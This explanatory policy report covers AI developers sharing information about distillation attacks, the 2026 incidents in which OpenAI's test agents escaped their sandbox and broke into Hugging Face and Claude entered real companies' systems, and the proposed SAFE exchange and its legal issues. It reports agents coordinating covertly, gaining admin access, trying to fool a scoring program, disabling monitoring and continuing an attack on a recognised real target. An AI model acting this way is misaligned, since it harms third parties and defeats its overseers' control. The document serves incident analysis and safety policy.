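MiniMax accounted for nearly 80% of the exchanges, while DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, accounted for about 1%. But DeepSeek's exchanges included some in which it asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and one of these could be more useful than several ordinary exchanges.

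Each account averaged roughly 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says it could see the copying only in the pattern across accounts. Hundreds of them sent variations of the same prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability, and some shared payment methods or coordinated the timing of their requests. A request for a careful data analysis would look harmless unless it arrived tens of thousands of times.

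Anthropic linked the accounts to the three companies using network addresses, technical details of the requests and other signs of shared infrastructure. It said some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of one campaign fitted MiniMax's product plans. Anthropic said it was highly confident in these findings, but it did not publish the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot check them.

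### What companies share to detect distillation

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Developers there can get around this by buying access from proxy services, which open large numbers of accounts and resell access to them. One network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

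These networks also resell other companies' models, so each company sees only part of the activity, and pooling information helps. Suppose three developers each investigate any payment card used by more than 20 accounts. A proxy service could open 15 accounts with the same card at each developer without triggering an investigation. If the developers compared their records, they would find 45 accounts using that card.

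Anthropic says it shares "technical indicators" with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, and that industry partners who had seen the same activity helped confirm some of its findings. It does not list the indicators or name the partners. According to Just Security, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested four kinds of indicator that American companies could usefully exchange: details of suspicious accounts, the networks they connect from, patterns in their behaviour, and hashed prompts.

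A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of text. Two companies that receive the same prompt will compute the same code, so they can find the match without showing each other what the customer wrote. But changing one word normally produces a completely different code, and the accounts Anthropic found were sending variations of a prompt. Behavioural patterns, such as hundreds of accounts taking turns to send similar requests, are harder to disguise.

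The speed of sharing also matters. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A list of suspicious accounts could be out of date within days if a proxy network keeps replacing them, just as an old ephemeris is little use after a satellite has manoeuvred. Signs of who operates the network should stay useful for longer.

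Even fast sharing will miss some copying. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that developers may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily, but preventing a copier from buying other people's conversations with a model is much harder. If those people were genuine customers, there may be no fraudulent account to detect.

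### How far the cooperation went

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter and called the collaboration rare. It named only three of the Forum's six members, so it isn't evidence that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft took part in the same way.

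Meserole described more limited cooperation when he testified in June. In remarks quoted by Just Security, he said that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had "not had a conversation about how to counter it".

The two accounts are compatible if the companies were exchanging signs of distillation but deciding separately what to do about them. For example, OpenAI could tell Google that a group of accounts looked suspicious, and Google could investigate and ban them under its own rules. An agreement between the companies to refuse a particular customer, or to delay releasing their strongest models, would go much further than sharing information.

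Just Security goes further than Meserole and says that American companies are not working together to stop the copying. That claim is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report unless the claim refers only to joint countermeasures. The article's writers also have a stake in the question, because their organisation contributed to a bill that would legally protect such cooperation.

Companies that act separately on shared information can still do harm if the information is wrong. A satellite operator who responds to a false alarm wastes some fuel, but a researcher whose unusual but legitimate work is flagged by one company could lose access to several leading models if the others accept the warning without checking it. The Forum has not said whether members verify each other's indicators or how an innocent customer could get off a shared list.

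### Safety threat or commercial threat

The agreement lets members use shared information only for safety and security. That limit is harder to apply to information about distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, because blocking distillation also protects a company's sales.

The safety argument is that a student model can learn dangerous abilities without learning the teacher's safeguards. If its developer releases it for anyone to download, nobody can monitor its users or cut them off, and users can cheaply retrain it to answer questions it would otherwise refuse. The danger is real, but it comes from releasing a powerful model without lasting safeguards. A model trained without distillation would pose the same danger if it had the same abilities.

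Distillation matters more if such models arrive months or years earlier because of it. Just Security reports Meserole's estimate that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation helped cut the lead to between four and six months. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that openly downloadable models were catching up with closed models in cyber abilities, from six to ten months behind in 2025 to four to seven months behind in mid-2026. But a shrinking gap doesn't show how much of the change came from copying and how much from the other developers' own research.

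Helen Toner, who heads a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, is more cautious. In Toner (2026), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, she accepts that there is strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models, but considers distillation unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She warns against assuming that their progress depends on theft. Distillation can replace some stages of training, but a company still needs skilled researchers, computing power and other data.

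Toner also describes distillation as common and "not inherently nefarious". Academics often use it on commercial models, and companies generally accept this as long as the researchers aren't building a competing product. The American companies therefore object partly to the competition. In her account, the Chinese developers broke a contract, which is less serious than the word "attack" suggests. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that Anthropic's accusations raise the question of where industry standard practice begins.

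Anthropic also has another interest in the argument. It supports restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China and says distillation strengthens the case for them, because large-scale copying also requires such chips. Its figures may still be right, but Anthropic would benefit from tighter rules on its competitors, so it is not a neutral judge of how much they gained from copying.

Still, the commercial motive may be useful. Toner recommends measures, including sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse, that also protect against other threats. The tools that find a network of fraudulent accounts copying a model could also find one planning cyberattacks. If companies build and connect those tools to protect their sales, the public may gain protection that companies would not have funded for safety alone.

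### Why competitors cooperated against distillation

OpenAI and Google published accounts of distillation on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic followed 11 days later. Bloomberg reported the companies' exchange on 6 April, less than two months after the first accounts. The general agreement, which had taken about a year to negotiate, was already in place by then. It probably made the new exchange easier, so the companies might not have cooperated as quickly without it.

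They also had an unusually strong common interest. Just Security notes that if several American companies have similar models, a copier may need access to only one of them. OpenAI could block every fraudulent account and still face a strong new competitor trained on Claude. OpenAI therefore benefits when Anthropic improves its defences, much as a satellite operator benefits when a competitor avoids a collision that would have scattered debris through both their orbits.

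Developers have less of a common interest in fixing an ordinary jailbreak. If criminals can misuse only Anthropic's model, OpenAI may gain customers who consider its own model safer. OpenAI still has a reason to want the jailbreak fixed, because a serious attack would hurt people and could bring stricter rules for the whole industry. But the benefit of a fix is less certain than the benefit of stopping a new competitor from copying the industry's best models.

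The information is also relatively safe to share. A suspicious network address or payment card helps identify the copier but reveals little about how Anthropic trained Claude or what its next model will be able to do. The copiers' targets do show which abilities they consider valuable, but competitors can learn much of this by using the public model. A warning about an unreleased model's dangerous capabilities is riskier to share because it reveals information about the sender's own work.

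The distillation case is therefore good evidence that AI developers will share information about an outsider who threatens them all, but weak evidence that they will report their own failures or reveal a new capability to a competitor. Even against an outsider, they are known to have shared information only to detect distillation.

This kind of cooperation also limits the wider exchange of safety information. The outsiders are AI developers whose models can be jailbroken and misused. If DeepSeek discovered that someone was using its model to plan a biological attack, a warning could help Anthropic and OpenAI look for the same person. But the Forum restricts its exchange to members, and three of them are using it to catch companies like DeepSeek.

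## The AI agent incidents of summer 2026 and the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face needed to be warned, as did other developers running tests like OpenAI's. This warning concerned a developer's own models, whereas the companies that exchanged signs of distillation were warning each other about outsiders.

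OpenAI was using ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. The agents worked in a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, called a sandbox. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out of the sandbox and entered parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for anything that would help them pass the test. A model built only for internal research did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

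### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Who found out | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent was using an unauthorised message board, and agents had reached the internet |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call responders | Agents in a cyber test were probing the internal network |
| 6 July | JFrog, a software supplier | Its software had a flaw, which OpenAI's agents had exploited |
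| By 16 July | Law enforcement | An unknown attacker had broken into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | The public, including OpenAI | The attacker was a system of AI agents |
| 20 July | Hugging Face | The agents were probably OpenAI's |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible |
| 27 July | Irregular, a testing company, and organisations that Claude had attacked | Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems |
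| 28 July | The public | OpenAI's agents had used accounts on four other services |
| 30 July | The public | Anthropic had found three incidents of its own |
| 26 August | The public | OpenAI had missed warning signs in May and June |

OpenAI had meant to keep most of its agents apart, but in May some of them began leaving messages for one another on a server that supplied them with software. The team that noticed this in late May also saw agents accessing the internet without permission, but this information evidently did not reach the people who later needed it.

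On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents overloaded the server, and investigators found that they had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident still did not know about the message board, and by the next day agents had internet access again.

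OpenAI passed on one warning quickly, telling JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software the day after investigators found the damage. The software industry has an established procedure for this, in which the finder tells the maker privately, the maker issues a patch, and the flaw gets a public identifier so that users can check whether it affects them. But the procedure dealt only with the flaw, and the agents, which were still looking for a way out, found another within days.

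A sharing agreement between developers would probably not have helped in June, because the people who could have sent a warning did not realise they had anything to warn about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs contributed to the incident.

### How the two companies found the connection

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, told users that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials. It advised them to replace their access tokens and said the company was still checking whether customer data had been affected. Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the agents or who was running them. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*,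 Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote after OpenAI's announcement that he had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated.

OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's post and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. OpenAI dates this contact to 17 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

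OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 19 July because of an alert about unusual activity in its systems. The next day its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in. It also said it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

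It is unclear when Hugging Face found that server name. If it had the name by 17 July, the two companies could have found the connection three days earlier by sharing their findings. The delay mattered because agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July.

After the close pass of December 2025, satellite trackers could at least tell that the unidentified object was one of the satellites from a single launch. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, but the attack could still have come from a criminal with a downloaded model or from a company that had lost control of its own test.

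Safeguards on other companies' models also hindered the analysis of the attack. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, which blocked its requests because the material looked like an attack. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. OpenAI has since brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models' cyber abilities. AI companies could arrange such access for likely victims before an attack, much as satellite operators exchange phone numbers before they need them.

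Hugging Face reported the attack to the authorities before OpenAI did. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* cites a Reuters report that someone had alerted the FBI well before OpenAI noticed its part in the attack. OpenAI's statement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) does not mention any report by the company to an authority, and it is unclear when it first made one. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that Hugging Face might or might not withdraw its complaint now that it knew who was responsible. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

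### What came out later

In its first statement, OpenAI named only Hugging Face as a victim. A week later it added that its agents had used four accounts on four other services. The same day, Modal, a cloud computing company, confirmed that the agents had broken into one of its customers' systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

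Hugging Face also revised its account. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists later corrections to how long the attack lasted, which datasets it involved and who had set up one of the outside systems the agents used. Such corrections are normal after a complicated incident. If both companies had waited until they were sure of everything, other developers would have learned nothing until late August.

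Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to share what it had learned. The August reports contained some of the most useful lessons for other developers. OpenAI found that agents in one training run had sometimes earned rewards after getting around restrictions, which may have taught them to do it more. It also found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks before the incident, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

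Some of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them were especially likely to look for ways to cheat. Other developers using ExploitGym could have removed the suspect tasks if they had known about them in July. A list of the task numbers would have revealed little about how OpenAI builds its models, though it would have shown rivals which tasks those models could not solve.

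OpenAI also let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spend six days at its offices examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack.

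In July OpenAI said its models had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. A developer that read only the July statement might have hidden its answer files better without addressing the agents' main reason for attacking.

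OpenAI limited the scope of the investigation, which did not cover the earlier events in training, OpenAI's own response or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not public. For intellectual property reasons, it removed some figures and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the investigators' private report. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

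Wijk and colleagues were also aware that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. Outsiders who depend on a company's permission will often face this pressure, whereas McDowell could reconstruct the Tiangong passes without anyone's permission.

### Anthropic checks its own tests

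OpenAI's public statement on 21 July led at least one competitor to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began a review in response on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. On 27 July it notified Irregular, which had supplied the test environments, and contacted the three organisations. By 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed the incidents publicly, it had reached two of them, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

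Anthropic's incidents had a different cause from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. Claude mistook real companies' systems for part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. It carried on after recognising that the target was probably real. In a different incident, a newer research model stopped when it came to the same conclusion.

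To have reason to search its records for similar incidents, Anthropic needed to know only that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed test. OpenAI's staff had seen this happen in late May. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, so a one-sentence warning in May could have led Anthropic to find them about eight weeks sooner and might have prevented any later ones. The warning would have revealed something about what OpenAI's unreleased models could do, but nothing about how OpenAI had trained them.

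Anthropic encouraged other labs to do similar reviews, but it is unclear whether Google, Meta or any other developer did. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had warned competitors privately before 21 July, for instance through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic's account mentions only the public disclosure.

The second company to disclose incidents may have an easier time than the first. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed how its own incidents differed: it had found them through its own review, Claude had not broken out through an unknown flaw, and the newest model had stopped. These differences are relevant to judging the risk, but they also make Anthropic look better than its competitor. A company that expects such comparisons has a reason to wait for another to disclose first.

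### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a common channel for such reports. The alliance, a group of technology companies that NVIDIA helped to start, had more than 120 members by then. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, describes the plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

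Under the draft, a company would report an incident or near miss in confidence. SAFE would make sure affected organisations heard about it in good time, and its participants would analyse the causes together without assigning blame. They would examine the whole system, including the model, its safeguards and tools, the people monitoring it and the suppliers. SAFE could then publish guidance, tests and detection rules for everyone. An independent body would govern it so that no single company could control the findings.

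The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a precedent. That system is also voluntary and confidential.

Confidentiality would be harder to keep in a case like July's. Hugging Face needed to know whose agents had attacked it, and once SAFE told the victim, it could no longer promise the reporting company confidentiality. The draft also leaves existing legal obligations in place, so a court or regulator could probably still obtain a report. The Linux Foundation's summary mentions no reciprocity condition like Stargaze's, and because SAFE would publish its guidance, companies that never reported anything could use it.

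Supporters argue that AI agents need a new channel because existing ones deal with software flaws. When a model uses access it should not have reached, says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish" (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). The same agent may behave differently the next time, so defenders cannot simply look for a fixed signature.

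The July intrusion supports much of this argument. JFrog could fix its software, but no patch from JFrog could stop OpenAI's agents from treating a rule as an obstacle. Anthropic's incidents fit even better, since Claude got in through weak passwords and other basic mistakes, and the open internet connection was a mistake in the test's setup. But Krell's description does not fit every part of an agent incident. OpenAI's agents used several previously unknown flaws that needed patches, and at least one received a public identifier. A company reporting such an incident would have to use both channels and make sure that the quick technical report did not replace the slower one about the agents.

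Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because the news rarely covers an agent that tests a boundary and fails. OpenAI had a near miss on 8 May, when an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through the software server and failed. Agents succeeded 18 days later. OpenAI could have reported the failed attempt only if someone there had noticed it, and it is unclear whether anyone did at the time.

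Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write the first draft. One had just been a victim, and most of the others sell security products or computing infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the incidents, are not among the named drafters. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the alliance's members. Amazon and Microsoft also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Because the alliance develops open-source security tools as well, joining it does not commit a company to reporting its own failures.

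When its backers published the SAFE draft in August, it had no launch date and companies had no way to file a report. The alliance later moved to the Linux Foundation, and Techzine reported that NVIDIA was stepping back so that no single vendor would steer it. On 3 September, Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) listed SAFE among the alliance's active projects but still called it "proposed". It is not clear whether any leading developer has contributed a report since then.

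### An incident report beside a conjunction data message

If SAFE goes ahead, its members will have to decide what a report should contain. Satellite operators long ago settled on a standard warning for close approaches between two objects in orbit, called a conjunction data message. The table compares this message with OpenAI's original statement of 21 July.

| Field | Conjunction data message | OpenAI's statement |
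|---|---|---|
| Who is involved | Identifiers for both objects | OpenAI's models and Hugging Face |
| When | Exact time of closest approach | No dates for the intrusion |
| What happens | Position and velocity of each object, in standard units | A description in prose |
| How certain it is | Covariance for each object | "Preliminary findings" |
| How serious it is | Miss distance, from which the operator can calculate a probability | "Unprecedented" |
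| What the reader can do | Move the satellite or stay on course | Depends on the reader's own systems |

Starlink's software reads the conjunction message and acts on it, but nobody could write a program that decides from OpenAI's statement whether Anthropic should stop its tests.

Some of the missing fields would be easy to standardise. A developer could state on a form when the incident began and ended, whether the agents reached the internet, which safeguards were off, how many outside organisations were affected and whether it has told them. Most of these answers would be short and reveal little about how a company trains its models. The answers would also have given Anthropic what it needed to start its review.

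Motive and severity are harder to establish. OpenAI and the METR investigators disagreed about the agents' motives, even though both had the transcripts. Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. That may be right, but a company has an obvious incentive to call an incident operational.

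Anthropic found incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Unlike a collision probability, this rate describes the past behaviour of several models in many different tests, so a developer cannot use it to predict what its next model will do in a new test. A satellite operator can calculate the risk of a particular pass because the same laws of motion apply to every satellite.

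The two kinds of warning also have different deadlines. A conjunction message is useless for avoiding a collision once the two objects have passed each other. An incident report can still help afterwards, but how soon it has to arrive depends on who needs it:

- Hugging Face needed a warning within hours. According to Willison, the agents went from running code in one small part of its systems to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours.
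- Other developers needed to hear before their next cyber test. Two days after OpenAI's statement was soon enough for Anthropic to stop its tests, though too late for the organisations Claude had already attacked.
- Researchers trying to understand why the agents cheated could wait weeks for reliable transcripts.

A single report cannot meet all these deadlines. A developer could send a short notice with the basic facts on the first day and correct it as the investigation goes on, as trackers send a new conjunction message when better data arrive. The analysis of causes could follow.

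An early notice is useful only if its recipient knows when to act on it. OpenAI has since given its staff something like a manoeuvre threshold. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Satellite operators may stay on course when their data are poor, whereas OpenAI's responders should pause in that case. Under this rule, if the alert of 27 June had counted as severe enough, the staff on call would have had to stop the test while they found out what the agents were doing.

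## Competition law, liability and mandatory reports

A developer that pauses a test after an alert still has to decide whom to tell. Its lawyers will want to know whether warning a rival could break competition law or later help someone sue the company, and whether the company must report the incident to a government. American law matters most for the existing exchange, because every member of the Frontier Model Forum is an American company or owned by one.

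### When an exchange between rivals breaks competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can break it by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. If Google told OpenAI that its next model was at least six months from release, and OpenAI gave Google a similar date, each could put off a price cut, knowing that the other was not about to overtake it. Customers would then pay more for older models.

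Courts judge most exchanges of information case by case, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They consider how recent and specific the information is, and how many companies compete in the market. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, so one company's current plans are especially useful to the others. Anyone whose business is harmed by an unlawful agreement can sue for three times the loss.

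The risk under competition law also depends on what companies do with a warning. Two developers that each ban a suspicious account under their own rules have acted separately, but if they agree beforehand to ban it, a court could treat the agreement as a boycott. A joint promise to hold back dangerous models would be riskier still, even if made for safety, because it limits what customers can buy. These risks help explain why the Forum's members told each other about distillation but, according to Meserole, never discussed how to counter it.

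In April 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint policy statement to reassure companies that properly designed sharing of cyberattack warnings was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Such warnings usually contain technical details, such as the network address behind an attack or the signature of a piece of malware, and reveal little about prices or business plans.

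The statement is useful guidance but not an exemption. It does not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the agencies can withdraw it, as they did in December 2024 with their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies that want more certainty can ask the Department of Justice whether it would challenge their plan. An electricity research institute did this in 2000 for an exchange of cyber-threat data and got a favourable answer.

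### The 2015 Act and its expiry date

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection. It exempts exchanges of "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures between private companies from federal antitrust law when the exchange is for cybersecurity purposes. It also protects companies from lawsuits over the sharing itself, as long as they follow its rules. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Act does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or the exchange of customer lists or future competitive plans.

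The Act is in force only until 11 December 2026, under a stopgap measure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). It has already lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*), once during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*).

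Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035. They hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

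If the Act expires again, it will still protect sharing that took place while it was in force, but not sharing after that. Members of a permanent exchange would therefore have to decide at each expiry date whether to stop sending warnings.

### A jailbreak, an account and a test result

Congress wrote the Act to address attacks on computers. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or the data on it. Some AI hazards fit this definition well, but others barely fit it. The table shows how the Act would likely apply to three pieces of information that a developer might want to share.

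| Shared information | 2014 statement | 2015 Act |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | Its reasoning applies, but it addresses only cyber threats | Covered if the jailbreak attacks a system or its data, otherwise doubtful |
| An account indicator, such as a network address | Close to its own examples | Covered for a cyberattack, doubtful for distillation |
| A test result for an unreleased model | Little help | Probably not covered |

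A jailbreak that gets a customer-service agent to reveal other customers' records threatens the confidentiality of data, so the Act probably covers it. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen could do far more damage, but it leaves the computer and its data unharmed, so the Act is less likely to cover it. Companies could probably still share the second jailbreak lawfully, since a rival learns nothing about prices from the wording of a prompt, but they would have to rely on that argument instead of an exemption.

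Whether account information counts as a cyber threat indicator under the Act depends on what the account was doing. A network address that criminals use to break into companies is a standard example. Distillation is harder to classify because the Act excludes actions that violate only consumer terms of service. The American developers could reply that the copiers used fraudulent accounts and that a contract with a business customer is not a consumer agreement. Both arguments are reasonable, but a court might not accept them. The companies would also have to avoid revealing their customers to each other when they share lists of suspects.

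The test result has the least protection. A developer that tells its rivals that a model due out in March can break into company networks by itself is describing its own future product, not an attack by someone else. The Forum's agreement covers this information under the term "capability of concern". A court could still find the exchange lawful if the safety benefits were large and the companies limited the effect on competition, for example by leaving out the release date and exact score and letting only safety staff see the warning. But a rival deciding how quickly to prepare its safeguards needs to know roughly how capable the model is and when to expect it.

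The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its legal arrangements to comply with antitrust law, but it doesn't explain how they cover information about capabilities. A developer can avoid part of the antitrust problem by reporting its own test results to a government agency instead, since this involves no agreement with a rival. An executive order that President Trump signed in 2026 provides for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Because that clearinghouse is for cybersecurity, it may not accept reports of jailbreaks that concern pathogens.

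### How a shared report can become evidence

A warning that a company sends lawfully can still be used against it in court. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July intrusion into Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law also covers deceptive business practices.

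California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

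California's lawsuit against OpenAI draws some of its evidence from the company's own publications. Attorney General Rob Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers could use both findings to improve their own monitoring.

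In response to subpoenas, OpenAI also gave the state redacted copies of a few dozen private messages it had sent to outsiders describing security incidents. The complaint does not identify the recipients, but a lawyer at another AI company can see that a warning to a rival might be obtained in the same way.

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law, including whether its statements about safety were misleading and whether testing a model can be a public nuisance. It is also unclear how serious the 80 incidents were, because "loss of control" could cover both an agent that briefly reached a blocked website and one that took over a server. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit singled out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports.

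California wants court orders that would change how OpenAI operates and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants up to $2,500 per violation of the unfair competition law from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court that counted each misled customer as a separate violation could impose far larger penalties. The court orders would probably matter more, since they could restrict how OpenAI tests its models.

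The suit could push other developers to disclose either more or less. Detailed reports give prosecutors material to quote. But California also faults OpenAI for disclosing too little and says the company refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. A company that responded to the suit by disclosing less would be repeating the behaviour that California complains of. The riskiest course is probably to publish some incidents and withhold similar ones, because a subpoena can reveal those that were withheld.

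The 2015 Act would not have solved OpenAI's problem, because it can protect a company from lawsuits over sending an indicator but not from lawsuits over the attack that the indicator describes. American aviation law goes further by barring the aviation regulator from using a pilot's confidential report to NASA to punish the pilot, except in cases of accidents or crimes. AI developers have no comparable protection for their reports to each other. A legislature that created such protection would have to decide whether an intrusion like July's counted as an accident and was therefore excluded.

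### What the statutes require

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law requiring some AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect at the start of 2026. New York lawmakers rewrote their Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to follow California's law more closely, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act sets out the reporting duty in general terms for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice adds the detail.

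| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main triggers | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Largely the same as California's | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches, under the code |
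| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour notice | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
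| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Largely follows California's | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for incident reports. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Deception by a model is reportable only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries may reveal more about new capabilities than incident reports do.

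The European code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines apply to the first report, and the company can send its full analysis later. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, but it still has to obey the Act.

The July intrusion would not clearly have met California's triggers for a mandatory report. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The state could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI by getting around its controls, but it would also have to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. If OpenAI filed a report, SB 53 would keep it confidential.

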